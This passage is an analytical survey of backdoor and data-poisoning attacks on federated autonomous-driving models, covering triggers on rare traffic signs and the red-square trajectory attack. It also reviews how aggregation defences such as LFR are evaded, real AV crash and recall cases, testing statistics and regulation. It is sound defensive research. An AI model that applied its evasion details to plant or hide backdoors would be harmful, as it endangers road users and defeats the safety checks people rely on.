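Herath and colleagues call their trigger "in-distribution" because the altered image could pass for a real photograph. Such an image can still be rare, and a stop sign with a blue hat is probably rare enough to meet the definition of an edge-case example that Wang and colleagues gave in 2020. The attack differs from the one on Southwest planes because somebody has to put the hat on the sign.

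Some signs are rare in a dataset even without an added object. Stop signs in Quebec usually have the word "ARRÊT", and Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down. GTSRB contains neither, but both belong in its stop-sign class, just as Southwest planes belonged in CIFAR-10's airplane class. A backdoor on such signs would affect every car that used the model in that region, without anyone altering a sign. *BadNets*, *Regula Sub-rosa*, SABLE and FIGhost all add something to the image or the sign, so none of them measures how well such a backdoor would work.

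The linear-layer explanation suggests that errors planted on the two foreign signs would behave differently. The Quebec sign is a red octagon like the German one, and some signs in GTSRB are only 15 pixels across, too small for their lettering to be legible. A network may therefore process the Quebec and German signs in almost the same way. An attacker could then hardly change its output on one without affecting the other, and training on honest clients' ordinary stop signs would keep correcting the error. This makes the Quebec sign more like the green cars of 2018 than the Southwest planes.

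The Japanese stop sign is a triangle pointing down, so it looks more like a German yield sign than a German stop sign. That should make it easier to attack separately, but a model trained on German signs might already read it as "yield" without a backdoor. If the attacker also chose "yield", an auditor would have the same difficulty as with the Swedish priests' sevens, because missing data alone could explain the error. "Priority road" would be more suspicious, since Stallkamp and colleagues found that models mostly confuse triangular danger signs with one another and speed limits with other speed limits.

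Testing such an attack would require many pictures of rare signs, which the usual datasets lack. Yao and colleagues, for instance, removed 30 of the 47 American sign classes because those classes had too few images. The synthetic dataset by Sielemann and colleagues has 168 German signs beyond those in GTSRB, with enough images of each for an experiment, but a model might respond differently to photographs than to synthetic images.

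An operator can check rare signs more thoroughly than added objects, because countries publish lists of their official signs. Sielemann and colleagues generated their images from such a list, and an operator could do the same for every country where the model will be used. No such list exists for objects that someone might attach to a stop sign. An operator could add random objects to correctly labelled stop signs during training, but this would help against the hat only if some were similar enough to it.

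## Trajectory prediction in jointly trained driving models

Many models in a car output numbers, such as the distance to the next vehicle or the path to follow, rather than picking one answer from a fixed list as a traffic-sign classifier does. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a federated model that predicts the car's path from a camera image.

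### A red square and a turn to the right

The group used the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of about 100,000 traffic scenes from 14 European countries, of which 80,000 were usable. The model outputs a path as 17 points ahead of the car, each with three coordinates, for a total of 51 numbers. The images needed no hand labelling because the car's positioning sensors had recorded where it went next.

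Four of the 40 clients were malicious. The server drew ten clients in each of 30 rounds and averaged their updates, so a round had one malicious client on average and none about 30% of the time. Every client received 60 new images per round, to imitate a car that can't store its recordings. The group divided the images at random, which it acknowledges is unrealistic, so honest clients had similar data. The experiment therefore can't show how the defences treat a client whose images come from unusual roads.

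The malicious clients pasted a red square onto some of their images and bent the recorded path to the right over its last five points. The attack worked only when the false path included a turn, not when it went straight or zigzagged.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used a photograph of a road in Singapore where a person held up a computer screen showing the pattern. The model predicted a path to the right, the opposite of the intended direction. When the researchers edited the person out, the predicted path was reasonable. This is only one scene, and the edit removed the person along with the trigger. A photograph of the same person with a blank screen would have been a better comparison.

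### How far the path moved

With no target label, there is no attack success rate to report. Garg and colleagues instead measured the model's average error over the last ten rounds, on the test images as they were (the training score) and on the same images with red squares (the backdoor score). Both scores compare the prediction with the path the car really drove. For one image, the error is

error = (1/17) Σ (|Δx| + |Δy| + |Δz|)

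where the sum runs over the 17 points and the Δs are the differences in each coordinate, apparently in metres. A larger gap between the two scores means a stronger attack. The scores are averages over five runs, and the table starts with the largest gap:

| Defence | Training score | Backdoor score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
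| PCA Defence | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

(The paper prints a gap of 0.33 for LFR, but its two scores differ by 0.39.)

These gaps look small, partly because they are averages over all 17 points and the attackers changed only five. If the whole gap of 0.33 came from those five, they moved by about 0.33 × 17/5 = 1.1 metres on average. They lie at least 95 metres ahead of the car, where a 1.1-metre shift is only a slight bend in the path. But the same average could come from sharp turns in some images and none in others. The paper gives no backdoor score for a model trained without the attack, so some of the gap may arise because the square hides part of the view.

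Multi-Krum has the smallest gap, but in individual predictions its models still turned when the trigger was present. The paper describes Loss Defence and LossFusion as effective against the backdoor in its results section, but states in its discussion that the attack evaded every defence. The discussion's claim fits the Singapore test better, since the model in that test was trained with LossFusion.

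### What LossFusion gained

LossFusion runs two defences that test models on images held by the server, then keeps whichever resulting global model has the lower error on those images. Loss Defence tests each returned model and discards the clients with the highest error. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) tests the combined model and removes the clients whose absence improves it most.

LFR can fail when two attackers partly cancel each other out. Suppose the best change to a weight is zero, eight honest clients send zero, and two attackers send +6 and −5. The average of the ten is 0.1. Removing either attacker moves the average farther from zero, to −0.56 or +0.67, so LFR keeps both. If it then removes four honest clients, the average rises to 0.17. Loss Defence would catch both attackers because each of their models performs badly on its own.

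The combination helped against untargeted attacks on the whole model. The table gives training scores, averaged over ten runs. Label flipping multiplies the recorded paths by −100, gradient ascent trains the model to increase its error, and model shuffling rearranges its weights. FLStealth, introduced in the same paper, increases the error while keeping the model close to an honestly trained one.

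| Attack | No defence | LFR | Loss Defence | LossFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 3.06 | 3.03 | 2.99 |
| Label flipping | 7.92 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 3.04 |
| Gradient ascent | 250.49 | 3.99 | 3.10 | 3.03 |
| Model shuffling | 4.40 | 3.07 | 4.44 | 3.01 |
| FLStealth | 342 billion | 42.48 | 3.03 | 3.09 |

LossFusion never did much worse than the better of its two parts. Against the backdoor, it did no better than Loss Defence alone, with a gap of 0.20 compared with 0.19. The server's images contain no red squares, so a backdoored model can do as well on them as a clean one. Garg and colleagues argue that an attacker has to get past both defences, but this holds only for attacks that raise the error on those images. A backdoor that gets past one defence can enter the global model whenever the server happens to select that defence's version.

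### When the output is a number

A small change to a classifier's scores usually doesn't affect its answer, because the same class still scores highest, but any change to a path model's prediction alters the path. A one-degree change in direction moves a car 0.87 metres sideways over 50 metres. The model's ordinary errors may be larger, but they vary from image to image and partly cancel as the car recalculates its path, while an error that is always in the same direction accumulates.

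A small shift should also be easier to plant. In the linear layer discussed earlier, the smallest weight change that shifts the output by v has size |v|/r, so halving the shift halves the change. An attacker who needs only a slight bend in the trajectory might therefore stay within a limit on weight changes that would prevent a sharp turn, although Garg and colleagues did not test this.

In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) attacked models that predict where other vehicles will go, and counted a shift of one metre as success. A lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car 1.7, which leaves a metre on each side. With 5% of the training data poisoned, one model's average error rose by more than a metre in 91% of scenes with the trigger. In 95% of scenes without the trigger, it rose by less than half a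 metre. Clipping and adding noise during training reduced the attack's success rate only from 91% to 89%.

The threshold is reasonable but crude. A sideways shift of 0.87 metres would count as a failed attack even though the car would end up 13 centimetres from the line, and a shift of 1.1 metres along the lane would count as a success even though the car would stay in its lane.

Defences designed for classifiers also have trouble with numerical outputs. According to *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), they cannot determine the attacker's target because there are infinitely many possible values. Since a group's mistakes can't share one wrong label, an auditor looking for a planted error could check whether they tend to be in the same direction.

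Low average error on recorded images does not guarantee good driving. *FedE2E* (2026) makes this point about earlier federated driving models and tests its own model in a simulator, where the model's outputs affect what happens next.

### Sharp turns as tail data

Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) note in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* that most paths in nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, are straight. A sharp turn or sudden swerve can therefore be an edge case even on an ordinary road with nothing added to it. If such manoeuvres make up 1% of the test images, a backdoor that adds three metres to the error on each raises the average error by only 0.03 metres.

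Messaoud and colleagues trained their model centrally and used another vehicle's behaviour as the trigger. They found that rare patterns worked best as triggers. With 30% of the training data poisoned, a rare sequence of slowing, speeding up and slowing again brought predictions to within 2.9 metres, on average, of the path the attacker wanted. Plain braking brought them to within 4.1 metres and did more damage to ordinary predictions. Rarity may not fully explain the difference, because the rare sequence was always the same, while the braking varied with the vehicle's speed.

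A vehicle at a fixed distance ahead or behind made a poor trigger because the data already contained many vehicles in those positions whose neighbours drove normally. These normal examples counteracted the false ones, much as honest clients' Southwest photographs did in 2020.

Correct examples can also help an attacker if they lie just outside the trigger. Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, attacked a model that prices financial derivatives and found that the attack needed correctly labelled examples all around the false ones. This is probably because the model's output varies smoothly, so the false values would otherwise distort nearby predictions and reveal the attack. Honest clients' examples of gentler turns might similarly confine a backdoor to sharp turns. None of these experiments tested a backdoor on a rare manoeuvre in federated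 training, so how well it would work is unknown.

### Vehicles without a central server

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) studied vehicles that send their models directly to their neighbours, each of which averages the models it receives. The task was threat detection, not vision. In a simulated network of 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data, the model classified radio messages as benign or malicious to detect attempts to flood the network.

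Each message includes the sender's position. The attacker changed the position in some malicious messages to one fixed point on the map and labelled those messages benign. When one vehicle trained alone, poisoning a tenth of its data made it accept 94% of malicious messages that gave this position. In the network, attacking ten vehicles led to an average acceptance rate of just over 20%, and reaching 90% required attacking 70 vehicles.

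Demir and colleagues conclude that training together makes the vehicles more resilient. Joint training did weaken the backdoor in the attacked vehicles, but the network average suggests that it also spread the backdoor to the others. If all 94 vehicles had trained alone and behaved like the one tested, attacking ten would have fooled those ten and left the rest almost unaffected, for an average of about 11%.

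The proposed defence removes training messages whose positions lie unusually far from the median, and it improved detection of malicious messages by 38.8% on average. It would presumably also discard honest messages from the edge of the map. An attacker who fully controlled a vehicle could choose not to run the defence.

### Who trains driving models this way

*Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* (NVIDIA, October 2024) describes a federated learning system that had been in production for over a year. It had trained about a dozen models, including one that identifies the car's path and one that predicts the paths of other objects. Its only two clients are NVIDIA's own training systems rather than cars, and about 30 data scientists used it. NVIDIA built it mainly because data laws restrict moving recordings between countries, and NVIDIA (2024) mentions combining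 Chinese and American sensor data.

Training across large numbers of cars appears to be much less advanced. Solooki writes in *From Pilot to Production* that most federated learning projects in transport are still pilots and rarely reach production at fleet scale. Solooki works for a company that sells federated learning systems, and so has little reason to understate their use. In July 2026 the EU's research partnership for smart networks still listed one project as a *Proof of concept (PoC) of use of federated learning in connected vehicles* (2026).

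Carmakers collect recordings centrally on a far larger scale. Škoda's *Volkswagen Group launches initiative for greater road safety* (2026) announced a programme for customers' cars in about 40 European countries, starting that January. If the customer consents, events such as emergency braking or a sudden swerve can trigger the car to send camera images and sensor data. Tesla owners can choose to share clips of up to 30 seconds for training, according to the company's *Customer Privacy Notice*. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reports that Tesla had logged nearly six billion miles with its self-driving software by the end of September 2025, though only a small part of that driving can have reached the company as video. According to Volkswagen Group's *Bosch and CARIAD deliver Level 2 driving system for the mass market*, Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's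 software company, equipped fleets of up to 1,500 working vehicles to record rare situations.

### One owner for all the vehicles

Central collection rules out model poisoning by customers, because they send recordings, not changed models. A customer could still supply misleading recordings, but the company can inspect them, which a federated learning server can't do. Messaoud and colleagues estimate that sorting 9,041 recorded paths into clusters would give a reviewer a 99% chance of finding a planted one after checking fewer than 200. Their calculation uses the known share of planted paths in each cluster, so a real reviewer would probably have to check more.

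NVIDIA owns both clients in its system and can presumably inspect the recordings within each country. An attacker would have to be an insider or break into one of the two training systems. But the server takes an update from only one client at a time, so rules such as the median or Krum, which compare updates from several clients in the same step, can't limit the attacker's influence on the model.

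A company that trained a model across its own robotaxis would have no rival members and would control the software in every car. The experiments with four malicious clients out of 40 may be a poor guide to that case. If all the cars run the same software, one security flaw could let an intruder control most of them at once, and defences that rely on an honest majority would then favour the attacker's updates.

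## Rare road scenes: recorded failures and what testing can reveal

Automated vehicles have already failed on unusual road scenes without anyone attacking them. Investigators and manufacturers traced most of the failures described here to design choices and software changes, and none involved a backdoor. These failures still help in judging what a planted error would do on the road, because a wrong label leads to a crash only if the rest of the vehicle's software fails to compensate for it.

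### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

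The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. The label then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never became "pedestrian". Whenever the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as stationary or, if a label lasted long enough, as travelling along the next lane.

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its limit of 7 m/s². It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms. After that it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown.

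The system mislabelled the pedestrian, which was a failure of perception, but the sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph, so steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it before it reached her. A system that kept her earlier positions could have predicted her path without classifying her correctly, and Uber later changed its software to do this. The long delay before braking and the lack of any allowance for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks were failures of decision.

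The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

### A lorry across the road

On 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla travelling at 69 mph on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a crossing lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla told investigators that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the lorry. Automatic emergency braking required the camera and radar to detect the same object, and they never did. Tesla also had not designed that braking for crossing traffic.

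This was mainly a failure of perception. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention. It had made a similar finding about the lorry driver in a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016.

Lorries often crossed the road at that spot. Security staff at the farm beside the road estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles entered or left every day. Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but its software let drivers use it elsewhere. Like the Southwest planes, the lorry was a common sight and an edge case only for the system.

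### Robotaxis and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that its robotaxis had stopped or begun to stop for such buses and then set off again too soon. The software had determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car out of the way. It had evidently detected the bus, so the failure was in deciding how to respond.

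The error appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected vehicles had new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

A backdoor could look the same, with an update introducing one specific error in a rare scene. Waymo found its school bus error through monitoring on the road, about a month after wide deployment, even though its engineers already knew that these buses needed special treatment.

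NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school bus violations had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

At least one later case had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

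Manufacturers don't always separate perception failures from decision failures. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo attributes collisions with chains and gates to how its system detected the object or how it responded. For a planted error, the difference affects which safeguard could help. A backdoor in a sign classifier corrupts perception, so data from another sensor or a map may contradict the classifier's output. But if the backdoor is in a model that outputs the car's path, it can corrupt the decision directly, even when all the sensor data are correct.

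### How many pictures a test needs

Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 road images. The German traffic-sign benchmark, GTSRB, has 12,630 test images, and the probability that a random set of that size contains at least one trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^12,630 ≈ 0.12

If a trigger appears in one image in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 random images for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. The benchmark's test set contains only 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each. If the trigger is a property of the sign itself and affects one sign in 100,000, the test set has about a 0.4% chance of including an affected sign.

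Even if a test set includes the trigger, testers may not notice the error. If the trigger appears in one image out of 10,000, a model that fails on it every time loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. For a model that is 99% accurate, chance alone typically shifts measured accuracy on 12,630 images by about 0.09 points.

Random sampling is a poor way to look for a rare failure, so a tester should collect images of the rare category deliberately. If a model reads 300 independent images of a rare sign without an error, its error rate on that sign is below 1% with 95% confidence. The reasoning is that a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would get through all 300 only 4.9% of the time:

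0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

But the images have to be independent. Thirty photographs each of ten signs also make 300, but if the model gives the same answer for every photograph of a sign, the tester has made only ten observations. Ten correct answers only show that the error rate is below about 26%.

Finding a strong backdoor takes far fewer pictures than ruling out a weak one. The aircraft backdoor in the BackFed benchmark worked on 46.6% of the planes under plain averaging, so testing five independent photographs of such planes would have a 96% chance of producing at least one error. The tester would still have to work out whether the error was planted or came from missing data.

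All of this helps only with categories the tester has thought of. Seeing a system read 300 Japanese stop signs correctly doesn't tell the tester how it will read a German stop sign with a blue hat above it. The number of possible categories also grows quickly when features combine. Two hundred kinds of sign, 20 objects that somebody might attach and five kinds of weather make 20,000 combinations. Testing each combination with five photographs would take 100,000 photographs, and testing each with 300 would take six million. Even then, the attacker could have chosen an object that isn't among the 20.

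### Results by type of scene

Reporting accuracy separately for each group of people or type of scene takes little extra work once the test images have the necessary labels. Without this breakdown, a good average can easily hide a bad result in driving. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Rivers describes cars that entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and also mentions Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure can be accurate despite these failures because it averages over all driving, and closed lanes are a small part of it.

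Collecting more rare scenes provides both test images and correctly labelled training examples. In the 2020 aircraft experiment, such training examples weakened the backdoor. Evidence from the road is less encouraging, because a repair based on past failures may not cover the next variation.

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and in May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the incidents to the software's wrong priorities, its failure to recognise the zones, or both. By the end of June, every affected car had software that recognised construction zones better and gave them more weight. Yet Rivers reports that Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

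California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo was still working on a repair in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

An operator can also keep its cars away from scenes they handle badly. Waymo did this after a car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down, but drove on because of a decision-making error. Waymo restricted where its cars could go through weather controls and map changes, an interim measure described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Such restrictions work against any cause of failure, planted or not, but only if the operator knows which scenes to avoid. The software must also enforce known limits, as the Delray Beach crash showed.

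### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle could run a detector that flags images unlike those in its training data, then slow down or ask a person. This doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance. But unfamiliar scenes are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a dangerous kind of scene makes up one image in 10,000, and the detector flags 90% of such images but also 1% of all others. In a million images, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Requiring several flags in a row would remove many false alarms but delay the response. Uber faced the same trade-off in Tempe, where it had delayed emergency braking to avoid reacting to nonexistent hazards.

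A model's own confidence is an unreliable warning, because training with false labels makes it give wrong answers with high confidence, as happened with the sticky note on a real stop sign. The density estimate that Wang and colleagues used to choose rare images could serve as a detector, but it relies on the network's internal responses. If the server computes it from a backdoored model, the attacker may have influenced those responses too. A detector trained separately on trusted data avoids this problem, although it may not flag a Southwest plane as unusual.

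Correctly flagging a rare scene does not ensure the right response. The Waymo car in Austin stopped and requested help at the right moment, but it passed the bus because the answer it received was wrong.

### Maps and second sensors

If a map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera reads a priority sign, the car can stop. This check works whether a blue hat, fluorescent ink or something no tester imagined caused the misreading. It covers only permanent signs on a current map, not temporary signs at roadworks. The map also has to come from an independent source, because a map built using the same backdoored model to read signs may contain the same errors.

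A second sensor can provide a similar check for obstacles, but the result depends on how the software combines the two sensors' outputs. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 100 and raise a false alarm in one scene in 1,000, independently. The last column assumes a backdoor that makes the camera miss every obstacle with the trigger.

| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed | False alarms | Obstacles missed with the trigger |
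|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both sensors detect it | About 2 in 100 | 1 in a million | All |

Requiring two sensors to agree before braking almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets a backdoor in one sensor's model disable emergency braking. The Delray Beach car's emergency braking required radar and camera to agree, so one sensor could not make up for what the other missed. Braking when either sensor detects an obstacle limits the damage from a backdoor but produces about 2,000 times as many false alarms.

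Cameras and radar do not fail independently, and both may struggle with the same unusual shape. Radar also can't read signs. A single model that combines camera and radar data would offer less protection than separate models, because an attacker who poisons its training could teach it to ignore both sensors.

### Certified bounds on one client's influence

Norm clipping limits how far a client can move the global model in one round, but not over a whole training run. With a limit of 0.1 per round, as in the 2019 handwriting example, an attacker who took part in 50 rounds could move the model by up to 5 if honest training reversed none of the change.

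A certified bound is a proof that a given number of malicious clients cannot change the model's answer on a particular input. Voting is one way to obtain it. For example, a server could divide 100 clients into 20 fixed groups of five, train a separate model with each group, and have the 20 models vote on each image. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it controls one vote no matter what update it sends.

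If 14 models answer "stop" and 6 answer "yield", three malicious clients in different groups could narrow the vote to 11 to 9, but "stop" would still win. A fourth could force a tie. In general, k malicious clients cannot change the answer if the winner leads by more than 2k votes. The proof holds whatever the trigger is, so it also covers edge-case backdoors that nobody has thought of.

Cao, Jia and Gong developed a version of this method with randomly drawn groups in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021). On handwritten digits, they certified correct answers for 88% of test images with 20 malicious clients among 1,000. Each model in the vote learns from only a fraction of the clients, and the resulting loss of accuracy could be much larger on road scenes, which are harder to classify than digits.

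The guarantee is also likely to be weakest on rare inputs. Models trained on few examples of a sign will tend to disagree about it, and if the vote is 11 to nine, one malicious client can force a tie. The vote also limits honest clients. If only one client has correctly labelled pictures of the Japanese stop sign, it can train only one model out of 20, and the other 19 can outvote it. A certificate guarantees only that the answer would stay the same, even if that answer is wrong.

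### Rules for vehicles and guidance on poisoning

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

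The evidence is a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle can drive safely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal also requires a safety management system, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Draft guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs covers normal driving, critical situations and system failures, but adds no new obligations.

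This approach suits rare scenes better than a fixed list of tests, because a car could pass every test on the list and still fail in all other scenes. But a safety case still depends on which scenes its writers considered. Monitoring can reveal the scenes they missed only after cars have encountered them on the road, as it did with the school buses.

Rare scenes and poisoned training data are covered by different documents. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, covers unusual scenes, including those the maker did not foresee, but excludes cybersecurity threats. UN Regulation No. 155 covers cybersecurity and requires carmakers to manage the risk of attack throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. Both documents are relevant to an edge-case backdoor because it is an attack that causes failures on rare scenes. A safety engineer who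 finds such a failure may attribute it to missing data and not tell the security team.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. These requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law, but the EU must take them into account when it writes further rules under that law for AI systems used as safety components.

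*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers backdoors and model poisoning in federated learning. It warns that determined attackers can get around aggregation rules meant to exclude malicious updates, and that clipping and differential privacy usually reduce accuracy without fully stopping the attacks.
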